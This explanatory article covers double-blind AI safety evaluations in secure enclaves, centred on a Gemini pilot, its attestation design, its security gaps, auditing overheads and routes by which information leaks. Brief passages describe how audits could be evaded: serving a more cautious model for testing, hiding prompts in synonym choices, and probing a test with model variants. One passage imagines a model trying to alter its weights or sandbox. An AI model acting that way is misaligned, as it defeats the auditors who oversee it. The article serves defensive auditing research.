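Zero-knowledge proofs can keep a provider's weights secret, but the provider usually sees every question the auditor asks. A secure enclave can hide the questions as well. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outside evaluators test a Gemini model in an enclave that hid the weights from the evaluators and the test prompts from Google. Google's partners were OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software; the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing; MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark; and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

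### The model, the prompts and the missing score

The partners describe the method in a joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and calls it "frontier-class". The model was the fastest and cheapest in its family and ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was about 13 months old when Google announced the pilot.

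AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

The technical report is inconsistent about what left the enclave. Its overview diagram shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but its description of AVERI's run says that AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them, so AVERI must have received full answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

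Nobody has published a safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Trask and colleagues do not state how many prompts either evaluator used. Outsiders can therefore learn from the pilot that two organisations can carry out such a test, but not how safe the model is.

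AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so the public evidence about the pilot's security comes largely from Google, whose access the pilot was meant to restrict.

### Earlier trials

*TRUCE* (2024) had already compared two ways to run a private benchmark. Both sides can give their secrets to a trusted third party, who then sees everything, or they can encrypt their secrets and send them to an enclave, where alone they are decrypted.

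OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tried the enclave in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used public substitutes, with GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of confidential questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computation. The researcher who wrote the test could see the model's whole architecture, which a company with a secret design would not accept.

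In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed to research the same problem with OpenMined. They plan to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and to use the findings in voluntary standards (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

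### Two secrets in one enclave

In a double-blind evaluation, two parties put their secrets into the same enclave, so each uses attestation to check the software before sending anything. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it updates a running measurement:

mᵢ = Hash(mᵢ₋₁, codeᵢ).

Here codeᵢ is the i-th layer, from the firmware up to the application. A change to any layer changes the final measurement, which the processor signs.

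The signed report also contains a nonce, a random number chosen by whoever requested the report. Without it, a dishonest operator could change the software and then send a report from before the change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same safeguard in a system for assessing grant applications.

A matching measurement shows that the enclave loaded the expected software, but someone still has to find out what that software does. If it has a reproducible build, anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file, and therefore the same measurement. A single person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

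This would be enough if both sides were willing to show all their code. But Google wants to hide parts of the code that runs the model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list might include adding and multiplying matrices, but not functions that can send data over a network. An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against these rules. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot read, because that code has no way to send the prompts to Google.

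### One evaluation, step by step

The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. The provider prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and grading code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation report with its own nonce, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
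4. If their code has to fit together closely, either party can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise with.
5. Each party sends its code and its secrets through an encrypted channel. The enclave created the key for this channel when it started, and the signed report contains the public half, so the channel can end only inside the enclave that the party has checked.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden passages, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
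7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the parties chose when they submitted the code. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Nobody inspects the result before it leaves. The parties therefore have to decide during the code review what the program may output.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing time. These obstacles will matter more as audits become compulsory. MINT Research notes that, from 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also points to a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that companies use.

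### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Running Gemini with only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary functions remained. This meant AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. It knowingly accepted this, but had to rely on other parts of the system to stop a hidden function from sending out AVERI's prompts.

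The pilot ran on Confidential Space, Google's enclave service. The source code of its operating system is public, and Google publishes the expected measurements. But outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because the build process uses private signing keys, so they have to rely on an external validation of that process.

Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud operator and a chip maker would normally have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud, owned the model and took part in the verification, so it could in principle have vouched for altered software without the chip maker's help.

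The pilot therefore protected AVERI's prompts well against accidents, such as being logged and later ending up in training data, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. An auditor could ask for a different cloud company and check the chip maker's signature for itself, but Google would then have to trust that company's data centre with its weights.

Trask and colleagues also do not describe how AVERI could check that the tested weights were the ones customers use. The weights entered the enclave after it had started, so a measurement of the software does not identify them. The enclave could hash the weights and include the hash in its signed result. If Google then served customers from enclaves that reported the same hash, an auditor could match the tested weights to the ones in use. Without such a check, a provider could submit a more cautious model for testing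 than the one it serves to customers.

If the enclave works as intended, the auditor can keep its prompts secret and reuse them on the next model, which the proof protocol of Luck and colleagues does not allow.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also help contain a dangerous model. They suggest that if the model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the measurement would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require the enclave to keep measuring itself as it runs, because a standard report covers only the code and configuration at the start and would not show later changes.

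### Looking inside a model

AVERI sent prompts and graded the answers, which requires only black-box access. Auditors may need to look inside a model to find hidden abilities, or dangerous knowledge that its developer failed to remove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, says that outsiders have very limited access to model internals and that even ordinary access is at the developer's discretion.

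In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) studied how providers could safely grant deeper access. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since tested one method on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, published on the blog of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells such services.

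The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 graphics cards. While it generated text, vllm-lens, a tool from UK AISI, copied its activations, the intermediate values in each layer. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the enclave's overhead at 33 to 38 per cent with the tool running, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary inference. For GLM-5.1, they report 33.4 per cent with the tool and 6.7 per cent without it. The 38 per cent figure appears to come from another run, which they do not identify but for which they report the times below.

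| How the model ran | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| With instructions sent one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| With instructions sent one at a time, and vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Most of the extra overhead comes from how the tool runs the model. A graphics card gets its instructions from the main processor, and one token can take hundreds of them. To save time, the software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The replay skips the code that vllm-lens uses to copy activations, so the tool turns recording off. The processor must then send every instruction separately, and enclave protection makes each one slower.

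Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured this delay on a newer card, the B300. Sending one instruction took 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it. For a token that needs 500 instructions, the extra delay adds up to about 9 milliseconds, but with a recording the processor incurs it only once.

Turning off the recording slows the model considerably even without an enclave. In the run shown in the table, vllm-lens made the model 3.5 times slower than normal without an enclave and 4.9 times slower with one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest replaying the recording for every layer except those the auditor wants to examine.

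The overhead of ordinary inference also depends on the software. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 per cent and did not measure the overhead in the pilot. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1 per cent to more than 100 per cent. The increase was smallest with software adapted to the enclave and largest when unadapted software served few requests at once. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of a few per cent on similar chips with the right configuration. Even a twofold slowdown would be small compared with the 70- to 95-fold overhead of a recent proof system.

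### What an auditor has to trust

An enclave is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and can hide the questions, but the auditor has to trust more people and equipment.

| The auditor relies on | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | To build secure chips and protect the keys that vouch for them | Not for soundness |
| Cloud operator | Not to attack the hardware; in the pilot, also to verify attestation honestly | Not for soundness |
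| Physical security | To keep attackers away from the machine | Not for soundness, though the provider's secrets still need it |
| Reviewed code | All the software that handles the secrets | The program that checks proofs, and the translation of the model and test into a circuit |
| Cryptography | Signatures, encryption and hashes | Commitments and the proof system |

The provider can compute a proof on any machine, because a false statement will fail the auditor's check whichever machine it used. An attestation report, however, can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. Someone who extracted the key from one genuine chip could sign reports about software that never ran in an enclave.

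Physical access is a particular concern when the auditor's prompts run in the provider's own data centre. Researchers have exploited some enclaves by tapping the memory connection, so an auditor should not treat as certain Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud operator could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

Systems with several graphics cards have another weak point. Verma and Drean explain that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, does not encrypt the links between cards. Data therefore passed unencrypted between the eight H200s in Pour Demain's test. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts these links. The Gemini pilot used only one card, so it avoided the problem, but Trask and colleagues expect future evaluations to need many machines.

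If the hardware's security fails, both the weights and the prompts can leak, because they are in the same place. By contrast, a flaw in a proof system might let a provider forge a result without exposing its weights.

### What the results can still reveal

An enclave protects data while the program runs, but it does not protect the program's output. Even with network calls banned, Google's hidden code could encode a prompt in the model's answers, for example by choosing between synonyms, and Google could recover the prompt if it received those answers. In AVERI's run, the answers went only to AVERI, which already had the prompts. AVERI's confidential report to Google could still reveal a prompt if it quoted one.

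The evaluator also learns something about the model from its answers. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer can carry at most about 8,300 bits of information. Ten thousand such answers carry at most about 10 megabytes, less than 0.1 per cent of the 16 gigabytes that 8 billion 16-bit weights take up. An evaluator could not extract all the weights from these answers, but could train an imitation on them, as a paying customer could.

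Activations reveal much more about the weights. Suppose one part of a layer multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results. If the inputs (1, 1) give 5 and the inputs (1, 2) give 8, the weights must be 2 and 3. In the same way, an auditor who sees the exact values before and after a matrix with 8,000 columns can calculate the whole matrix from 8,000 independent examples, which a few long texts could supply.

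*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes an interface that gives auditors useful signals without the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information they can take out. For example, an auditor might receive the share of prompts on which a detector found signs of deception, but not the activations. The enclave hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

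Differential privacy cannot hide the weights without making the audit useless, but it can protect individual test questions. Suppose Google receives only the number of harmful answers to 1,000 secret questions and suspects that the test includes a certain question. It could submit two versions of the model that differ only in how they answer that question. If the count changes by 1, Google knows that the question is in the test.

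The enclave could prevent this by adding Laplace noise to the count before sending it to Google. With ε = 0.5, the noise would obscure a change of 1 but shift the reported rate of harmful answers by less than 0.6 percentage points about 95 per cent of the time. AVERI could still receive the exact count. Google could average out the noise by submitting many versions, so the auditor would also have to limit the number of submissions.

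If the prompts come from real conversations, the noise has to hide everything one person contributed. Google's system for analysing AI use already combines enclaves with this kind of per-user protection, but on a small scale. According to Google's USENIX slides, it runs a model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs at a time. If the evaluator also receives the model's answers, an answer could still repeat a user's phone number.

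Information can also leak through timing. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between graphics cards could reveal details of a company's system. An operator who sees how long each answer takes might also guess which prompts the model refused, since refusals are often short. Adding noise to the score would not prevent this. The enclave could instead take the same time over every answer, though this would waste some computation.
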